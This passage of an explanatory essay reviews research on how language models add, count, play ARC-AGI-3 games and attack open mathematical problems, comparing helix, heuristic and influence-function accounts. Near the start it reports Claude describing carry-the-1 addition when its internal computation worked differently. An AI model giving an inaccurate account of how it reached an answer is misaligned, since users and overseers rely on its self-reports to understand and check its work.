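The last-digit path resembles the table of single-digit sums in Levesque's Book B, though none of his books combines a table with an estimate. The researchers also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in other kinds of text, including a citation whose year could be worked out from the journal's volume number, where a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not help.

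When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the usual method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written. If so, Claude derived the total but drew its explanation from the training text, and the explanation was wrong about how it had reached the total.

### A helix

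In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models it studied represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the paper calls the whole arrangement a generalised helix. Counting upward goes once round the four circles every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. A number's position on the first circle shows whether it is odd or even, and its position on the third gives its last digit.

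For 36 + 59, 36 is six-tenths of the way round the circle of period 10, and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which ends halfway round, at the numbers ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the sum is 95 hundredths of a turn, but neighbouring numbers are so close together there that a little noise in the network would leave only a rough total. Combining the last digit from the first circle with the rough total from the second gives 95, much as combining Haiku's two paths does.

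In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers' helices to the last token of the question. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later layers read the answer from it. To test whether the model used the helix, the researchers gave the model a different sum, such as one with 21 in place of 36, and replaced its internal state for 21 with one calculated from the helix formula for 36. This raised the score of the answer to the original sum by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real state for 36.

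They couldn't find the step that turns two helices into one. They suspect the models use the same trigonometric formulas as the small network, but acknowledge that rotation could be one of several methods in use. The helix for the total also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, although Llama was the best at adding.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found many individual neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

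No single neuron of this kind can determine the answer, but several together can. Suppose other neurons favour answers that are even, that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and that lie between 140 and 160. The even numbers from 150 to 180 with the right remainder are 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 is also below 160. The researchers call such a collection a "bag of heuristics" because the rules apply in no particular order.

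About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough to account for most of the model's performance. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a pattern people had defined. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy on questions that fitted it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model could still answer many of those questions because other neurons also contributed to the right answer.

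Its mistakes did not come from having too few relevant neurons. On average, more of them applied to questions the model got wrong, but together they gave the right answer a slightly weaker push. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, such as memorised answers. (They began with the first saved version that was good at arithmetic, so they could have missed one.)

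Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models work out sums by combining many memorised rules, or heuristics. They place this method between a robust algorithm and memorisation of the sums themselves.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The two papers disagree partly because they describe different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that responds whenever the total ends in 5 is a heuristic, but it can also be responding to a position on the circle of period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted wave-like formulas to the responses of the most important neurons in GPT-J. When these formulas replaced the neurons' real inputs, the model performed about three-quarters as well.

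An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, also found a division between size and remainder. It reports that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the total, while attention computes properties such as whether the total is odd or even. The later studies attribute most of the calculation to the MLPs, so the evidence that the model uses both kinds of information seems stronger than the evidence about where it processes them.

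*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the algorithmic and heuristic accounts by following multi-digit sums through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. The structure of the question becomes readable first, then features of the calculation, then the digits of the total, and finally the token the model will write. This order is useful to know, but it fits both accounts, because a set of heuristics could also produce the digits before the final token.

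Disagreement remains over how a model gets from 6 and 9 to 5. It could store one entry for each of the 100 pairs of digits, or use a single calculation for all of them. Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 looks like a table entry, while the helix would allow one calculation. These findings come from different models, so both explanations could be right. But Kantamneni and Tegmark haven't found the calculation, and the separate entries in Haiku could depend on a circular arrangement of the digits.

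The evidence is clearer against the two extremes. If the model looked up whole sums in a table, it would not need a last-digit feature that also works in citations, and removing one type of heuristic would not affect a whole class of questions. A textbook algorithm would work through the columns from the right, and none of these studies found a large model doing that. They found that the model stores small pieces of arithmetic and combines them by computation.

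Such a mixture of small tables and estimates might be enough for a model to write long totals from the left, but these studies don't show whether any model does this. In the 20-digit example, a rough estimate of 560 + 899 is enough to establish that the sum is over 1,000, so a 1 carries into the group to its left. The model has to look further to the right only if two groups add up to exactly 999, which happens about once in 1,000 random pairs.

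### Which documents an answer depends on

Researchers can also look for the method in the training text. An influence function estimates how the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted slightly more or less in training. This avoids training a new model for every document.

In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues applied the technique to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their training text. They compared factual questions with three simple kinds of mathematical problem. The answers to the factual questions appeared among the most influential documents more than half the time with the smaller model and more than a third of the time with the larger one. The answers to the mathematical problems hardly ever appeared there.

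The models also relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. In mathematics, a document that influenced the answer to one problem tended to influence the answers to others of the same kind. Many of these documents contained a formula or code for solving such problems. We would expect this pattern if the models store facts separately but learn one procedure for many problems.

The researchers sampled only a small part of the training text, so they could have missed influential documents that did contain the answers. Measuring a document's influence also doesn't show what the model learned from it. A page of worked sums might have taught the model a method, or just reinforced that 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

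Even when a model answers a factual question, the training document that influenced it most needn't state the answer. Also in 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues traced the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters through more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Their method was the best at finding documents that affected the model's predictions, but an ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. The influential documents and those stating the fact became more alike as models grew and trained on more text. Many documents that don't state a fact can still affect the answer, perhaps because the model learns a name or a type of question from them.

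### What would show a general procedure

Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Yetman proposes that an internal state represents something if four conditions hold: the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, doing so makes robust behaviour possible, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Reading the digits of a total from a layer, as in *Addition in Four Movements*, shows only that the first condition holds. Experiments that replace or remove internal states are better evidence because they can show the causal role.

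These experiments also leave gaps. Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, mainly tested questions that the model answered correctly, so they explain its successes better than its mistakes. With 1% of its neurons active and the rest held at their average, GPT-J completed 80% of the prompts. The other 20% could depend on rarer heuristics or on stored answers to particular sums. Anthropic says its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that people choose the categories and may overlook a pattern that has no simple name.

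These models are all older than the ones that added 100-digit numbers without a mistake, and most of the evidence comes from numbers short enough to fit in one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads digits one at a time might work differently.

The evidence for a general procedure would be stronger if researchers could describe the model's steps and use that description to predict its answers to random new sums, including the wrong ones. If the description includes a carry, changing the internal state that holds the carry should change the next digit and nothing else. The same parts of the network should also do the same job in every column. A patchwork could pass some of these tests on short numbers, so researchers would need to repeat them on longer ones.

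Researchers have come closest to this with small models built for the purpose. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithms it used. They then copied its parameters into a larger model, which they trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model did both accurately and used the copied parts for both.

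## How models do on questions their training could not have answered

Researchers can trace only parts of what a large model computes, so they also test models with questions whose answers can't have been in the training text. The simplest way is to draw numbers at random from a set too large for any text to cover, as with the 20-digit sums. Testers can also change the rules of a familiar task so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. They can write new tasks and keep them private, though this is hard with a commercial model because testing it means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. Finally, they can pose a problem believed to be unsolved. If it really is unsolved, the training text contains no answer to copy.

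These precautions make the answer new, but the model may still reach it by a familiar method.

### Altered rules and altered numbers

In base nine the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. So 47 + 38 is 86: 7 and 8 make fifteen, which is one nine and 6, and the carried 1 makes 8 with the 4 and the 3. A model with a general method for adding columns only has to change the number at which it carries, while a model that relies on familiar sums will write 85. (The tester has to pick sums with a carry, because 41 + 32 is 73 in both bases.)

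*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared the usual and altered versions of 11 tasks, including arithmetic in other bases and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes the correct answer to an input *x* as *f*_w(*x*), where *w* is a set of background assumptions, such as the number base. The tester changes *w* and keeps the rest of the task the same. A model that has learned *f* in general should do about as well on both versions.

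GPT-4 and the other models tested did substantially worse on the altered versions, even when they could write out their working. A separate check tested whether they had understood the change. For example, one could ask what number comes after 38 in base nine (40). GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the task, so it hadn't simply misread the instructions. But in most cases the models did better than random guessing, which suggests some of their ability carried over.

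People can add in base nine, but they too are slower and less accurate in it than in base ten. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that familiarity helps. Only a drop to the level of guessing would suggest that the model had no transferable method.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed while the rules stayed the same. It generated 50 versions of each problem, and most models scored lower on these than on the originals. Adding a sentence that seemed relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that some of the fruit was smaller than average, lowered performance by up to 65%.

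The smaller differences are weak evidence, because a model that is right 90% of the time will usually score anywhere from 84 to 96 on a set of 100 questions, and new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. A drop of 65% is far too large to be chance. Still, school problems seldom contain useless information, so a model that subtracts the small fruit may have misjudged what the questioner wanted. One wouldn't expect that mistake from a model reciting the original answer.

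These experiments are now out of date because they used models from 2023 and 2024, most of which had no special training in working through problems at length.

### Longer calculations

*Faith and Fate* (2023) tested how well models multiply as the numbers get longer. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, but its accuracy was close to zero with four-digit numbers.

Random slips can't easily explain such a steep drop. Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and with four-digit numbers it takes sixteen. If GPT-4 had followed this method and made independent slips, its 59% accuracy on three-digit problems would mean about 94% accuracy on each product, which would give 39% on four-digit problems. The researchers concluded that such models match parts of a calculation to parts they have seen in training, without necessarily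 learning a systematic method.

*Faith and Fate* also contains a proof that errors must win in the end. To multiply an *m*-digit number by an *n*-digit one, a person works out *n* partial products and adds them up. Suppose that a model gets each partial product wrong with some fixed probability ε, however small, and never makes a mistake in the addition. Wrong partial products could still add up to the right total by luck, but the chance of this is less than

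10^*m* × 0.1^*n*

which shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. The probability of a wrong answer therefore approaches 1. The proof is sound, but it applies equally to a tired accountant who knows exactly how to multiply. It tells us that long calculations fail unless somebody checks them, and nothing about whether the method is general.

The pattern of a model's errors can help show whether it failed because of occasional slips or because it reached a limit. The three leading models that Mohsenvand tested got all sixty 100-digit sums right but missed five of sixty 300-digit sums. If they made mistakes at a constant rate, those five misses imply about one mistake for every 3,400 columns, which would give them roughly an 18% chance of getting all sixty 100-digit sums right. The results are therefore compatible with one procedure and occasional slips, though sixty sums are too few to exclude a limit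 somewhere between 100 and 300 digits.

### Losing count

Counting is simpler than adding, and models fail at it in a different way. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models lists such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. They find it by choosing the length that best separates the lists the model usually counts correctly from the longer ones it usually gets wrong.

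Every model whose limit could be determined lost count, at a median of 50 items. The best reached 627. Between the oldest and newest models, the median limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold.

Accuracy fell too abruptly for these failures to look like occasional slips. If a model had the same small chance of a mistake at every item, the list would have to become about seven times longer for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. In most of the measurements, accuracy fell that far when the list grew by about a tenth of the model's capacity. The limit also depended on details that shouldn't affect a general counting procedure, such as the separator between items. One leading model could count 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs.

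In the first version of the study, *Counting as a minimal probe of language model reliability*, Dai and Fan concluded that models count with a limited set of internal states and start guessing once these run out. In the current version, they report instead that in six models with public parameters, a weakened signal of the count survives in the early layers beyond the models' counting limit, but the later layers don't turn it into an exact answer.

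Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, found something similar with lists of only 3 to 15 items. They tested seven open models, several of them from 2024. With lists of common words, one Qwen model was right every time for ten items but 5% of the time for eleven, which it tended to count as twelve. When the models answered wrongly, though, a simple formula applied to their internal states could recover the true count 85–96% of the time. A network that answers wrongly may therefore still have worked out the right count, although it may not use this information.

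Dai and Fan compared 77 models with their reasoning modes on and off, which partly tests the objection that people also lose count and that models should be allowed to write out their steps or run code. The typical pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. A note such as "20 so far" helps only if the model can find the twentieth item again, which is hard because all the items look the same. Reasoning raised the median capacity 4.6-fold on a task in which objects swap places, where a model can write down which object is where after each swap.

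A program can count a list of any length that fits in a computer's memory. But if the model has to copy the list into the program, it may also make mistakes in copying. The two models that Dai and Fan tested on this started to corrupt the list after a few hundred items. To avoid these errors, the program has to read the original text directly, and then the program does the counting instead of the model.

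Any of these models could easily store a table of 627 answers, so the counting argument can't establish whether they did. The study is more useful as a warning about tests. Someone who tested a model only on lists of up to 80 items could find no errors and conclude that it had learned to count.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of Chollet's puzzles, appeared in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. At each turn the model receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted moves. It has to find out by playing what the squares represent, what the moves do and how to win. People given no instructions solved all the games.

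The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Each game has several levels, and for each level a model finishes it earns

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure is that of the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions as this person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An overall score of 25% could therefore come from finishing every level at half the human's efficiency, or from finishing a quarter of them perfectly and failing the rest (if all levels had equal weight).

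ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, gives these as the best scores on games it hasn't published:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March figure is a revision, since the best score in the first reports was 0.37%. That score was low because models failed to finish levels. ARC Prize planned to stop a model after it took five times as many actions as a human, so any level it finished would earn at least 4%.

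The harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model receives at each turn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports same-day results with two harnesses. The Standard harness passes on only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. Astra scored 99.9% with this second harness.

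The model had the same parameters for both scores, but 62.7% measures how well it plays from its notes, and 99.9% measures how well it plays with much more of its earlier thinking available. The higher score is therefore not a later or more accurate version of the lower one. Only scores from the same harness are comparable over time. However, the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The extra material is Astra's own reasoning about the game, so it can't contain a rule that Astra didn't work out or already know from training.

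Other harnesses do contain outside help. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness for a game they knew, and it scored 97.1% using a strategy that people had supplied. On an unfamiliar game it scored 0%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software with knowledge of the test built into it.

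In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That would be a large gain on the Standard harness, but only a tenth of a point on the other one.

Stored answers can't explain these scores, because the right move depends on rules the model learns only by playing. ARC Prize observed Astra writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is hard to explain if models only repeat familiar sequences.

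Familiarity may still explain part of the improvement. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, the researcher Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

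If Opus 5 could name the rules before seeing the effect of any move, it must have recognised the type of game. That is close to Chollet's picture of a model that retrieves a stored program and adjusts it. It would have had to revise its first guess to do well on a game with a strange combination of rules. But these are single games from one private test, and they don't show how much Astra relied on recognition.

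### Problems nobody had solved

GPT-5 found existing papers that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had missed on problems his website listed as open. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, many of them decades ago. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

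This was useful, because old results can be hard to find when they use different terms. But the answers were copied in the sense used here, and the people who announced them thought they were new. Even if a problem is reputed to be unsolved, someone has to search the literature to establish that an answer is new, and the model may be better at that search than the person checking.

A list of problems chosen in advance also shows how often a model fails. One such list is the FrontierMath Erdős set, from the research institute Epoch AI. In September 2026, a run with a fixed budget solved 2 of its 68 problems.

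OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The model's success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because one problem may have led to several results and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor ones.

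By late November, about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had a version in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so an error in the reasoning behind these results is very unlikely. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims and that its assumptions are reasonable.

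The rest depend on human readers, who have already had difficulty with them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. It revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors that may be serious. One mathematician told a colleague that the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

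For now, it is reasonable to treat the formally checked results as probably correct and to reserve judgement on the others. Even if many of the others fail, a model that proves dozens of new theorems is doing more than repeating stored answers. Any result that somebody had already proved, as in the Erdős episode, would be an exception.

It is harder to establish what the model was given to start with, because OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, which could have contained anything from a bare question to a detailed plan. Certain problems are so specialised that some mathematicians suspect the model chose them. If it did, it could have picked problems that suited its methods, and its successes would be weaker evidence of how it would do on problems chosen by someone else.

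A proof may also draw on someone else's unpublished ideas, which a search of published papers can't fully rule out. In September, OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

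### Telling recombined from derived

A model that correctly proves an open problem cannot have copied the proof, but it may have combined familiar pieces in a new order, as with SKILL-MIX. Here the pieces are known lemmas and techniques. Mathematicians also often solve problems by noticing that a method from one field works in another.

Every step of a Lean proof follows one of a small number of logical rules, and the training text contains many examples of each. If any arrangement of familiar steps counted as recombination, every proof would be recombination, including those by mathematicians. The recombination view is testable only if its defenders state in advance which arrangements a recombining model can't produce.

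Some might say that a language model can combine pieces of knowledge only in ways that resemble combinations it has seen in training. If so, its accuracy should depend mainly on how close the nearest training example is. If the model instead applies a general procedure, its accuracy should depend mainly on how many steps the problem takes and how hard each step is. A test could vary the closeness of the nearest training example separately from the number and difficulty of the steps.

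Suppose researchers invent an arithmetic operation that takes as many steps as column addition and explain it in the prompt. They first check that the model can carry out each step, then compare its accuracy on the two operations using problems with 5 steps and with 50. If, for example, the model got 99.8% of steps right in both operations, it would solve about 99% of the short problems and 90% of the long ones. If it got only 90% of steps right when it had to combine them in the new operation, it would solve about 59% of that operation's short problems and fewer than 1% of its long ones. The second result would favour recombination, because the model could do every step but had trouble combining them in an unfamiliar way.

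The researchers would need access to the whole training text, including the problems used in reinforcement learning, to know how unfamiliar the new operation was. Otherwise, the model might have succeeded because it had practiced something very similar. The researchers could also remove the closest examples and retrain the model, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did with passages of text, to see whether the ability survives. If it does, they could look for the same internal steps in both operations, using the methods researchers have used to study addition circuits.

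In mathematics, researchers could train a model only on texts written before a particular method was invented, then give it problems that later mathematicians solved with that method. If the model came up with the method, it could not have found it in a later paper. Historians could probably still trace parts of the method to earlier work, as they do for the people who invented it. The researchers would therefore have to decide before the test how much of the method the earlier texts already contained.
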